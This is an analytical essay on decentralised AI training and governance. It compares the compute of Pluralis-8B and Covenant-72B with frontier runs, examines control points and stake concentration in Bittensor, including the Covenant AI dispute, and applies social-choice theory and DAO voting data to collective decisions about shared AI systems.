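Pluralis itself ran about 44 of the roughly 100 nodes, including all those in the first and last stages. Its machines also did all the averaging, and its gatekeeping service decided who could join.

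Avraham and colleagues judge the model by its training error, not by tests of what it can do. The error ended at 2.41 and stayed close to that of a data-centre run, which had a slightly lower error but covered fewer than half the steps. Both runs used the same compression, so comparing them measures the harm done by unreliable nodes but not any harm done by compression. The model was also trained on little text for its size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many.

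### The distance to the frontier

A common rule of thumb gives the computation in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. C counts single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For Pluralis-8B it gives 2.6 × 10²², a little below the 3.1 × 10²² that Pluralis measured, since the rule leaves out some of the work.

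The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and 19,000 times that used for Pluralis-8B. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the compute used for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap is probably wider for the unpublished runs of late 2026.

For scale, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives figures for Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model by Meta. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a fully open model that trains on donated data-centre chips. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so only those active weights count towards N.

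| Model | Where it trained | Weights (active) | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as much |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 600 times as much |
| Marin 535B (planned) | Data centre | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times as much |
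| Llama 4 Behemoth | Data centre | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 10 times as much |

In December 2025 Epoch AI also put the gap at about 1,000-fold. But it found that decentralised training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink about four-fold a year and close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years.

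Epoch AI thinks the growth of decentralised training depends more on chips than on bandwidth. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, many of them idle at any given time, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. The difficulty is persuading the chips' owners to take part. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over a hundred days, that rate would provide 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin, which pays its contributors, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could buy an AI site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold but wouldn't reach the frontier this decade.

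The runs of 2026 seem to have fallen behind the trend. Covenant-72B used less compute than the largest decentralised runs that Epoch AI counted in December 2025, which used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Keeping up with the trend of 20-fold growth a year would have required a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Larger models have been announced, but a model with more weights was not necessarily trained with more computation. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* describes the training of a 100-billion-weight model as the largest decentralised run ever announced. The run used 48 A100 chips in five American data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of centralised training. Even at their full rated speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to do as much computation as went into Covenant-72B, so Orion-100B almost certainly used less. The group that took over Covenant's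 part of Bittensor planned to train a model with a trillion weights in May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz, but the group does not appear to have published a result.

The same methods help companies that already have large data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 198. In real training runs, its models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional ones. A company that links its own sites this way doesn't have to recruit, pay or trust strangers, so better methods alone won't close the gap between distributed and centrally built models.

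### Starting from an open model

Owners can avoid most of these problems by downloading a model someone else has trained. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, were some months behind the best closed ones. Covenant-72B was more than three years behind when it came out, as it was much weaker than GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. For now, someone who wants a capable AI under their own control does far better to download one of the leading open-weight models than to use a jointly trained one.

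Ordinary computers can run fairly large models. At the Computex trade fair in May 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft announced RTX Spark, a chip for laptops that can perform a quadrillion operations per second. Stanger writes that it can run a model with 120 billion weights and describes such a model as approaching frontier capability. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, as is common, the model would take up about 60 gigabytes.

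The largest models are far bigger than that. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), an automated news digest, puts Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 3 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, 25 times as much as those of the 120-billion-weight model. The chipmaker Cerebras spreads them across 59 of its giant chips.

Twenty-five owners could pool their laptops to hold such a model, but it would be slow to use. A language model normally generates one token at a time, so each token would have to pass through all 25 laptops. If each transfer between laptops took 30 milliseconds, a 400-word answer would take more than six minutes. On the Cerebras system, a transfer takes two millionths of a second. The laptops could serve many people at once by working on different requests at different stages, but each person would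 still wait. Toth and Oprisa try to avoid the delay by producing a whole sequence in each pass. They tested the speed of this method on a network the size of a 76-billion-weight model, spread across three internet hosts.

Owners can also improve an open model together, which needs much less communication than training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Nodes can generate attempts independently, using a copy of the model that is a few training steps old, and send back only text. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B. The company returned to a centralised set-up for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

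All of this still depends on somebody paying for the original model. The strongest open models are mostly paid for by the Chinese companies that publish them, and those companies could stop publishing. Other funders have begun to take part. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing for the Marin model, which Open Athena planned to finish pre-training on 1 December 2026. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model with about a trillion weights on public computers in the European Union. These projects reduce dependence on any one company, but the donor or public body that supplies the chips can also withdraw them.

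### Networks of specialists

A network of specialist models needs no joint training, because each owner can adapt an open model to a particular job. Stanger proposes a federation of small AIs run by libraries, unions, tribal nations and other local institutions. One example is a county historical society whose AI draws on a century of deeds, newspapers and oral histories. When a resident asks about her grandmother's farm, the AI cites the box and folder that hold the source. If she spots a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive.

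Such an AI could easily beat a frontier model on questions about the county, since the frontier model has probably never seen the records. It would do worse on hard problems in mathematics or programming, where success depends on the strength of the underlying model, and adding more archives to the network wouldn't help. The network would match a frontier model in general ability only if one of its members ran a comparable model, and the others might then come to rely on that member for everything difficult.

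Passing work between specialists also creates errors. If three components each handle their part correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 86% of the time. Components that check one another could do better, provided they don't all build on the same model and share its mistakes.

The cost would be modest by the industry's standards. Stanger estimates $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years for a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions, and $50 billion to $75 billion over five years for a full national system. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. The quality of the resulting system is much less certain, because nobody seems to have tested a network of separately owned specialists and a leading single model on the same broad set of questions.

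## Who holds control in the networks that exist today?

The teams behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B invited strangers to join their training runs, but each run still had control points. Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI trained its model, has them too. It is the easiest of these systems to examine because its records of payments and stakes are public. In April 2026, a dispute arose over whether one of Bittensor's founders still ran it.

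### How Bittensor works

Bittensor consists of subnets, each of which is a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, storing files or training a model. Payments are in TAO, the network's cryptocurrency. A subnet's creator decides what the work is and how to score it. Miners do the work, and validators test and score the miners. Anyone else who owns TAO can add it to a validator's stake and receive part of the validator's earnings in return. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* counted 128 subnets in May 2026, twice as many as in early 2025.

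Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, explain how the network turns scores into payments. Let S_i be validator i's share of the stake in a subnet, and W_ij the score it gives miner j. The blockchain first finds a ceiling, C_j, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. It lowers any score above the ceiling to the ceiling and adds up the results:

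R_j = sum over all validators of S_i × min(W_ij, C_j).

Each miner's pay is proportional to its R_j.

The ceiling stops a minority of validators from inflating a friend's pay. If validators with 40% of the stake give a miner a score of 1 and the other 60% give it 0.1, the ceiling is 0.1, so the high scores count as 0.1 too. But the same rule lets validators with a majority of the stake deny a miner any pay by scoring it at zero, however highly the others rate it. The others also earn less for disagreeing, because validators' earnings depend partly on how closely their scores match the stake-weighted consensus.

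Since February 2025 each subnet has also had its own token, which people buy with TAO. Before that, the 64 largest validators decided how much newly created TAO each subnet received, but now the market largely decides. From November 2025 to July 2026, a subnet's share depended on how much TAO people were moving into or out of it. Since then, it has depended mainly on the average price of the subnet's token (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*).

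### Three keys

None of these roles lets anyone change the rules of the blockchain itself. That requires an authority called sudo, programmers' term for permission to do anything on a computer. According to Bittensor's mid-2026 guide, *Governance*, sudo belongs to the Triumvirate, which holds three keys of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation that developed the network. It also says there is "no on-chain voting today".

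Bittensor's 2025 documentation described a Senate of large validators that had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. An attacker would therefore have needed to compromise a member of the Triumvirate and also control most of the Senate's seats. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software without replacing it, so the formal check on the Triumvirate was weaker in 2026 than in 2025.

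Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, a notice from late August 2026, shows how an upgrade happens. An automated system builds the new program from the published code and submits one of two required approvals. The Triumvirate supplies the other, and the upgrade then takes effect. Anyone can build the program independently and compare it with the official version byte for byte, which makes changes hard to hide. But people who spot a bad upgrade can't vote it down. The rules are stored on the blockchain and nodes load the new version automatically, so node owners don't have to install it.

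Supporters can make a reasonable case for this arrangement. Bittensor's roadmap acknowledges that the model is centralised and says that it helped to get the network started. A network that holds so much money also needs someone who can fix bugs quickly. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) put the TAO staked on the root network, which spans all the subnets, at $1.03 billion. The July upgrade closed a security flaw in the system's crowdfunding code, and a long public vote on such a fix would reveal the flaw to thieves before it was closed.

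### Who holds the stake

Scoring within subnets depends on stake, so it matters how many people hold that stake. Lui and Sun analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held a median of about 90% of a subnet's stake, and less than half in only three subnets. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority of the stake, which would be four wallets or fewer in a subnet of 500.

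Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with Bittensor. But the underlying records are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates the concentration of voting power because it covers all wallets, most of which belonged to miners, whose job is to do the work rather than hold stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%.

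One person can also own many wallets, in which case real concentration is higher than the figures show. Conversely, an exchange can stake tokens for thousands of customers. Gaspar reports that the exchange Kraken ran the second-largest validator on the root network in April 2026, though its customers may own the tokens.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. For miners, high rewards may partly be the cause of large stakes. A miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its pay, but a miner that earns a lot of tokens and leaves them in place will end up with a large stake. The performance score is also a poor test of quality, because it measures how far validators agree about a miner.

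The data end the day before the redesign that introduced subnet tokens, and nobody appears to have repeated the study since. Gaspar's company sells Bittensor data and would benefit from more interest in the network, but Gaspar still found in May 2026 that the top 20 to 50 holders in many subnets owned most of the tokens in circulation.

Concentration may fall as subnets grow. Lui and Sun found it lower in subnets that were older or had more wallets. But in some subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, fewer than 1% of wallets could still form a majority. They suggest capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile, so that a majority would require about 20% of wallets. However, a rich holder could get around the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets, a form of Sybil attack.

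### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's most valuable subnets, including the one that trained Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, had earlier worked at the Opentensor Foundation. On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after the company announced the model, Dare said it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the network's promise to have no single controller "is a lie". Dare wrote that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he chose.

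He also accused Steeves of four specific acts against Covenant AI:

- suspending the payments of new tokens, called emissions, to its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its own community channels
- deprecating its subnet infrastructure (marking it as obsolete) without agreement
- selling large amounts of tokens, visibly and at moments of conflict, to put economic pressure on the company

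TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. Covenant AI sold all of its subnet tokens, and their prices dropped by as much as 40% almost immediately, at the expense of the other holders.

Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards. He added that his sales had affected emissions in the same way as anyone else's would.

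On moderation, Steeves said that Dare had closed the channels himself. Steeves said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism, and had later restored the ability. On infrastructure, he wrote that he was "not even sure what this one means". He said the token sales were small, less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and that he had a right to trade.

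He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. This was the most important allegation, because three keys protect a network no better than one if the same person can tell all the holders what to sign.

Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, but that seems too generous, since Steeves's replies are only one side's account. On emissions, Dare and Steeves may both have been partly right. Under the rule in force that April, a subnet's income depended on the flow of TAO into and out of it. Any large investor could reduce a subnet's emissions by selling the subnet's tokens, without special authority. We can't tell from Steeves's figure of 1% how much his sales mattered, because it is relative to his own investments, not to the size of the market.

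The software did contain a switch for emissions. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists a change titled "Only Root Toggles Subnet Emissions" in the upgrade of 27 May 2026. "Root" means the authority the Triumvirate exercises through sudo. The title suggests that someone else could use the switch before then, but it doesn't show who, or whether anyone had used it against Covenant AI.

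Being able to leave gave Covenant AI some protection. Its model and code were open, so it could carry on elsewhere, and the fall in TAO's price gave Steeves a strong reason not to drive away other teams. The miners would be harder to move, since many were anonymous and the company might have had no way to reach them. Bittensor kept the subnet, where other people soon started training a new model.

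### Ownership by locked tokens

On the evening of the exit, Steeves announced that Bittensor would invent "lock-based subnet ownership", which would require a subnet's owner to lock up tokens to stay in charge. Investors would then see well in advance if the owner was preparing to sell and could move their support to another team.

The result is a score called conviction. According to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*, the locks reached the main network in the spring, but they did not affect ownership until the July upgrade. If someone permanently locks an amount m of a subnet's tokens, their conviction after t days is

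conviction = m × (1 − e^(−t/43)),

so it reaches about 63% of m after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Under the July rule, a subnet more than a year old became open to challenge once the conviction of everyone in it exceeded 10% of its tokens. Ownership then went to whoever had the most.

The developers soon changed this. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* records that since 14 August a single key has had to reach 18% on its own. At July's rates, a challenger who locked a quarter of the eligible tokens would reach 18% in about 55 days. The current owner has an advantage because the owner's locks count in full immediately.

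Locks would have given Covenant AI's investors some warning. Under the default type, half of the tokens unlock after about 90 days, so the company could not have sold everything in one evening. Gaspar points out that an owner might still sell locked tokens through a private deal. The reform also makes ownership depend more on wealth, since a rich investor can now take a subnet from the people who built it. The Triumvirate still controls the contest for ownership. It approved the 10% rule and then the 18% rule, and it can change how fast conviction grows.

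### The vote that has not arrived

The other reform, which was planned before the dispute, would take sudo away from the Triumvirate. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes an early version of the plan from a group called Church of Rao. In February 2026, Steeves presented governance changes intended to achieve full decentralisation by the end of the year.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated on 3 August, sets out the steps a proposed change goes through. Up to 20 appointed proposers may submit a change. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it, and two of its three members must approve. Up to 32 people then review the change. Sixteen seats are for the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, and 16 are for the largest stakeholders on the root network. The holders of these seats change every 60 days.

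If 75% of the reviewers vote in favour, the change takes effect immediately. If 51% vote against it, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect after one to two days, even if nobody votes. If 32 different people filled the 32 seats, opponents would have at most two days to gather the 17 votes needed to block a change.

This would be a limited check, because the reviewers could block changes but not propose them. They also could not replace the Triumvirate, because a change to its membership would go through the same process, which starts with the Triumvirate's own approval. The second stage has no effect until the review seats are filled.

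Bittensor has missed several dates for the vote. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* ("Const" is Steeves's online name) reported that it would arrive in the summer. On 11 June, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) said the code was unfinished and not yet running even on a development network. A draft of Bittensor's *Governance* page described the system as live from 24 June. The August plan corrected this by saying that the main network still used sudo. Bittensor's *Releases*, which lists upgrades up to October 2026 and the next one planned, doesn't mention the vote. With less than a month of the year left, the Triumvirate therefore still appears to be in charge.

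### Gatekeepers in the training runs

Avraham and colleagues write that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized", although they want to build a protocol that works without central coordination. Every new node had to pass through a single service called the Authorizer, which checked that the node was running unmodified software, assigned it to whichever part of the model was short of nodes, and limited how fast new nodes could join. Pluralis also ran the services that monitored the nodes, and contributors downloaded their starting weights from copies that Pluralis's nodes had saved.

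Pluralis had a practical reason for doing all the averaging on its own machines, which had fast and reliable connections. If a node left while averaging a portion of everyone's weights, all the others would have to fall back on their own values for that portion.

Avraham and colleagues also say that no participant ever holds the complete model. That was true of each node, but Pluralis had nodes in every stage, so the company had every part of the model.

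People who trust one another could train a model without the Authorizer, using only the nodes that hold the weights and the programs that route data between them. A network needs a gatekeeper when strangers can join, because some of them may be careless or malicious.

Covenant AI dealt with strangers differently, by testing their updates in each round. According to Lidin and colleagues, a validator ran these tests and announced to the network which updates it had chosen. It gave a negative score to nodes whose updates improved the model more on random text than on their assigned text, a sign that the nodes might be copying someone else's work. A run that accepts updates from anyone needs some such filter, but one party doesn't have to control it. Several validators could score the same updates, as they do elsewhere on Bittensor, although this would again raise the question of who holds the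 stake.

The developers also decided how the training proceeded. They lengthened the schedule when fewer nodes took part than expected, and they reduced how far each round's updates moved the shared weights when progress stalled late in the run. Contributors could leave if they disliked these decisions, but the published account doesn't mention any vote.

The run also depended on Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Participants shared their updates through its storage service, so their nodes didn't have to connect directly. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts. This dependence would be fairly easy to remove, because another storage provider could replace Cloudflare, and using several at once would be safer still.

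### Agents on the owner's own laptop

An AI that runs entirely on one person's computer doesn't depend on a gatekeeper or on strangers, but the company that supplies it still controls its permissions. Those permissions might determine which files it can open, which websites it can use and what it can buy without asking. The user can switch it off but can't necessarily decide how it behaves while it is on.

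Stanger argues that such an agent "answers to its maker before it answers to its owner". The article cites Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, who worries that a reader's software might visit three thousand pages while the reader sees none of them and has no way to check whose interests guided the selection.

As with the Triumvirate, central updates are useful because the company can close a security hole on millions of laptops at once. But an AI can run locally without the company having the final say. The company could let users refuse permission changes while still accepting security fixes. Users with enough technical skill can also run open weights inside software they are free to edit, though they then have to look after its security themselves.

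Stanger's preferred alternative, a federation of AIs run by libraries and other local institutions, would also have control points. Each institution's board would set the limits on its AI and have to vote to renew it, for instance every three years. Users would at least know who was in charge, and Stanger wants them to be able to take their data and history to another provider if they disagree with the board.

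The table below sorts the control points by whether the system needs them. A need of the design is a job someone must do for the system to work, even if a different person or a larger group could do it.

| System | Control point | Holder | Passing stage or need of the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Approving upgrades | The Triumvirate | Sole control is meant to be a passing stage, but the replacement is late and keeps the Triumvirate as its first step |
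| Bittensor subnets | Scoring miners | Validators with most of the stake | Need of the design, since scores count by stake; the concentration may ease |
| Bittensor subnets | Setting the task and the scoring rules | The subnet's owner, whom a large holder of locked tokens can now replace | Need of the design |
| Covenant-72B | Choosing which updates to include | Whoever ran the validator | The filter is a need of an open run; having one validator is not |
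| Covenant-72B | Storing and passing on updates | Cloudflare | Passing stage; other providers could do it |
| Pluralis-8B | Admitting nodes through the Authorizer | Pluralis | Some check on strangers is a need; a single gatekeeper may be a passing stage |
| Pluralis-8B | Averaging weights and running the first and last stages | Pluralis | Probably a passing stage, if outside nodes become reliable enough |
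| Agent on a user's laptop | Writing and revising permissions | The vendor | Not a need of the design; it lasts as long as vendors choose it and users accept it |

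## How could billions of owners with conflicting interests make joint decisions?

Bittensor's planned reform would let up to 32 people review each change to the network's rules. A general-purpose AI with an owner in most households would have billions of people to consult, who would disagree about much more than software upgrades. The owners could avoid most of these disagreements by deciding separately, but they would have to make some decisions together.

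### Which decisions have to be joint

An owner can decide alone what to store in a database, which model to run, whose requests to answer and when to switch their machine off. If two owners disagree about these choices, each can do as they like.

Other rules work only if everyone follows the same ones. Two components can't exchange messages unless they use the same format, an admission rule does little if half the nodes ignore it, and an upgrade that only some nodes install may split the network. Message formats are the easiest to agree on, because most owners care more about having a common format than about which one it is. Admission rules and upgrades help some owners and hurt others, so owners have more reason to fight over them.

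Some decisions mainly affect outsiders, such as the builder whom a network falsely reported as convicted of fraud. Each owner who handled the report decided individually how carefully to check it. The owner pays for checking, while the builder gets most of the benefit, so an owner who thinks only of income will check too little. Careful owners may even lose customers, because they have to charge more or answer more slowly. It also isn't enough for most owners to be careful. If 990 of the 1,000 databases holding the false report delete it, an agent looking for news about the builder can still find it in the other ten.

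A joint decision won't necessarily help her either, since the owners could vote to avoid the work of checking. If billions of people own components, she is probably an owner too, but she has only one vote on a matter that hardly concerns anyone else. She has a better chance with a general rule about accusations, because any owner might be the next to face a false one.

### A majority that goes in circles

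Suppose that the owners are choosing such a rule and have three options:

- **Open:** components may repeat any accusation that somebody has published.
- **Sourced:** components may repeat an accusation only after finding a court record that supports it.
- **Closed:** components may not repeat accusations against private individuals.

The owners fall into three blocs:

| Bloc | Share of votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
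|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search services | 40% | Open | Sourced | Closed |
| News archives | 35% | Sourced | Closed | Open |
| Households | 25% | Closed | Open | Sourced |

The households have a practical reason for their ranking. They can block all accusations with a simple filter or let them all through, but they can't afford to look up court records.

Open beats Sourced by 65% to 35%, Sourced beats Closed by 75% to 25%, and Closed beats Open by 60% to 40%. Whichever rule the owners adopt, a majority would prefer a different one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the owners first vote between Open and Sourced, Open wins and then loses to Closed. If they start with Closed against Open, the final winner is Sourced, and if they start with Sourced against Closed, it is Open.

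Other voting methods produce a winner, but not always the same one. The Borda count gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second. Sourced wins with 110 points per 100 voters, ahead of Open with 105 and Closed with 85. Instant runoff removes Closed, which has the fewest first places, and passes its votes to the households' second choice, Open, which wins with 65%. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three respectable methods pick three different winners.

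### What the theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such trouble. When there are at least three options, we might want a method to meet four conditions:

- It accepts any rankings that voters submit.
- It produces a collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two, whatever the voters think of Z.

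Arrow's theorem shows that the only methods that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the last condition. Suppose someone proposes Open-2, a reworded version of Open that every bloc ranks just below the original. First place is now worth three points, and Open wins with 205 points to 145 each for Sourced and Closed. The order of Open and Sourced has reversed, although no voter has changed their mind about the two. A bloc could win such votes by proposing near-copies of its favourite rule.

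The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting methods that always pick a single winner, don't use chance, and let at least three options win. Every such method is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Under instant runoff, for example, the news archives got Open, their last choice. If they had pretended to favour Closed, their second choice, it would have won immediately with 60%. One voter among billions could almost never change a result by lying, but a delegate who votes on behalf of millions could.

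There are several ways around these theorems, all with drawbacks.

**Restricted preferences.** Cycles can't occur if all owners see the rules as running from lax to strict and each prefers rules closer to their favourite. The households break this pattern by ranking the middle option, Sourced, last. If they had ranked it second, it would have beaten both others. But no one can make billions of people see a question the same way.

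Ratings show how strongly people feel, which rankings don't, but people can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first person can pull the average down to 4 by rating it 0 instead. The median, or middle rating, would stay at 6, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. Using the median works well for questions whose answer is a number, such as how many days a database may keep a record.

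**Lotteries.** The owners could draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. They would have no reason to lie, because a ballot only matters if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. However, Closed would win a quarter of the time, even though 75% of the owners prefer Sourced. Chance may be more acceptable when an AI answers the same disputed question many times. Conitzer and colleagues point out that any single answer will leave out some considerations, so varying the answers might be fairer.

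The search services could bargain with the households by paying for a free tool that looks up court records. The households would then have no reason to rank Sourced last, so Sourced would probably win. Three blocs can make a deal like this, but millions of separate households would first have to agree on someone to negotiate for them.

### Who gets a vote

One vote per person seems the fairest rule, but it is hard to enforce on a permissionless network, which identifies participants only by their cryptographic keys. A computer that creates 10,000 keys a second can make a billion in about 28 hours, so one person voting under many keys (a Sybil attack) could outvote hundreds of millions of people. The network could check identities, but whoever kept the register could then refuse to list someone.

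Organisations that already vote online seldom check voters' identities. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members use tokens to vote on shared software and funds. Thirty-four let people register to vote anonymously, so nobody could tell how many wallets belonged to the same person. Only two checked identities. In Goldfinch, one of those two, less than half a percent of the tokens were registered to vote.

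*A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² tokens. Ten votes cost 100 tokens, so strong influence is expensive. But someone with ten accounts can buy one vote with each for a total of 10 tokens, so this method needs identity checks too.

Voting by stake stops owners from gaining votes by opening more wallets, because 100 tokens carry the same weight in one wallet or in fifty. But it lets rich people buy control, even briefly. Pahari and colleagues describe a buyer who acquired a large stake in the lending service Aave just for the duration of two votes. They also cite a study of 28 attacks on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), ten of which relied on buying tokens on the open market.

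Making voters lock up their tokens seems to stop this, since no DAO in the sample that required it had suffered such an attack. But many holders don't want to lock up their tokens for years, so they hand them to intermediaries, which pass on most of the income and keep the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in the exchange Curve, where holders must lock tokens for four years to get the most votes.

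Votes could instead depend on how much computing, data or useful work each owner contributes. This gives more say to the people who keep the system running, but contributors will aim for whatever the network measures, and whoever chooses the measure largely decides who gets the votes. Counting computing power, for example, would let the owners of data centres outvote the owners of gaming cards. Insiders can be powerful even without such a rule. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.5% of them, the project's own developers, administrators and other contributors had enough votes on average to decide alone.

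A panel of randomly selected owners scales best to billions of people. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether it represents a million people or eight billion. Panel members could spend weeks studying a question, which few other owners would do. But a thousand people are easier to bribe than a billion, and whoever chooses the experts and the reading material can steer them. The people who agree to serve may also differ from those who decline. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* says that participants in public design sessions are usually activists, academics and "professionals in the participation industry". The network would still need a reliable list of people to draw from, because if it drew from a list of keys, someone who held 90% of them would get about 90% of the seats.

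### What happens when token holders vote

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs in which token holders can delegate their votes. In the median DAO, turnout was 4.3% of the token supply. The largest delegate held 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%.

Many organisations require a minimum number of votes, called a quorum, so that a small group can't decide for everyone. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could do so alone, though that delegate can still be outvoted. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass unless holders delegated more.

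Pahari and colleagues found that the ten largest holders had over half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs they studied. Where voting required registration, holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens on average. Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges or in lending services, which often give customers no way to vote. Voting power was similarly concentrated in Bittensor, where a few wallets could usually outvote everyone else.

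Most of these DAOs run financial software, and many of their members presumably bought tokens as an investment. People might take more interest in an AI they use every day. But joint decisions take time, and each person in a large electorate has little reason to spend that time. If a billion owners each spent ten minutes a day on a single proposal, they would spend 167 million hours a day, equal to the full-time work of about 21 million people. Yet each owner's vote would almost never affect the result. Even if everyone else voted by tossing a coin, a billion votes would produce a tie only about once in 40,000 elections. If the electorate leaned even slightly one way, a tie would practically never happen. Most owners would therefore have good reason to ignore the vote or delegate it.

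Adding more members doesn't seem to spread power either. Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs whose tokens had a higher total value had more delegates and more token holders, but their votes were not detectably more evenly distributed. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Letting people split their votes among several delegates may help. Pahari and colleagues found that 0x, the only DAO in their study that allowed this, was the only one where delegation made voting power less concentrated.

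### Markets and forks

Markets let people coordinate without agreeing on anything. If owners stop using a carelessly run database, for instance, it loses income. But customers with more money have more influence, and the builder isn't a customer. Her interests would affect the market only if careless owners had to pay for the harm they caused. For example, each owner could put down a deposit and lose it if they spread a false accusation. The owners would still need a joint rule requiring deposits, and someone to decide which accusations were false.

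People who lose a vote can also fork the system. The best-known case is the split of Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took a large amount of ether, the network's currency. To get the money back, Ethereum's users would have to rewrite a record that many of them thought should be permanent. Wilcke wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to do this.

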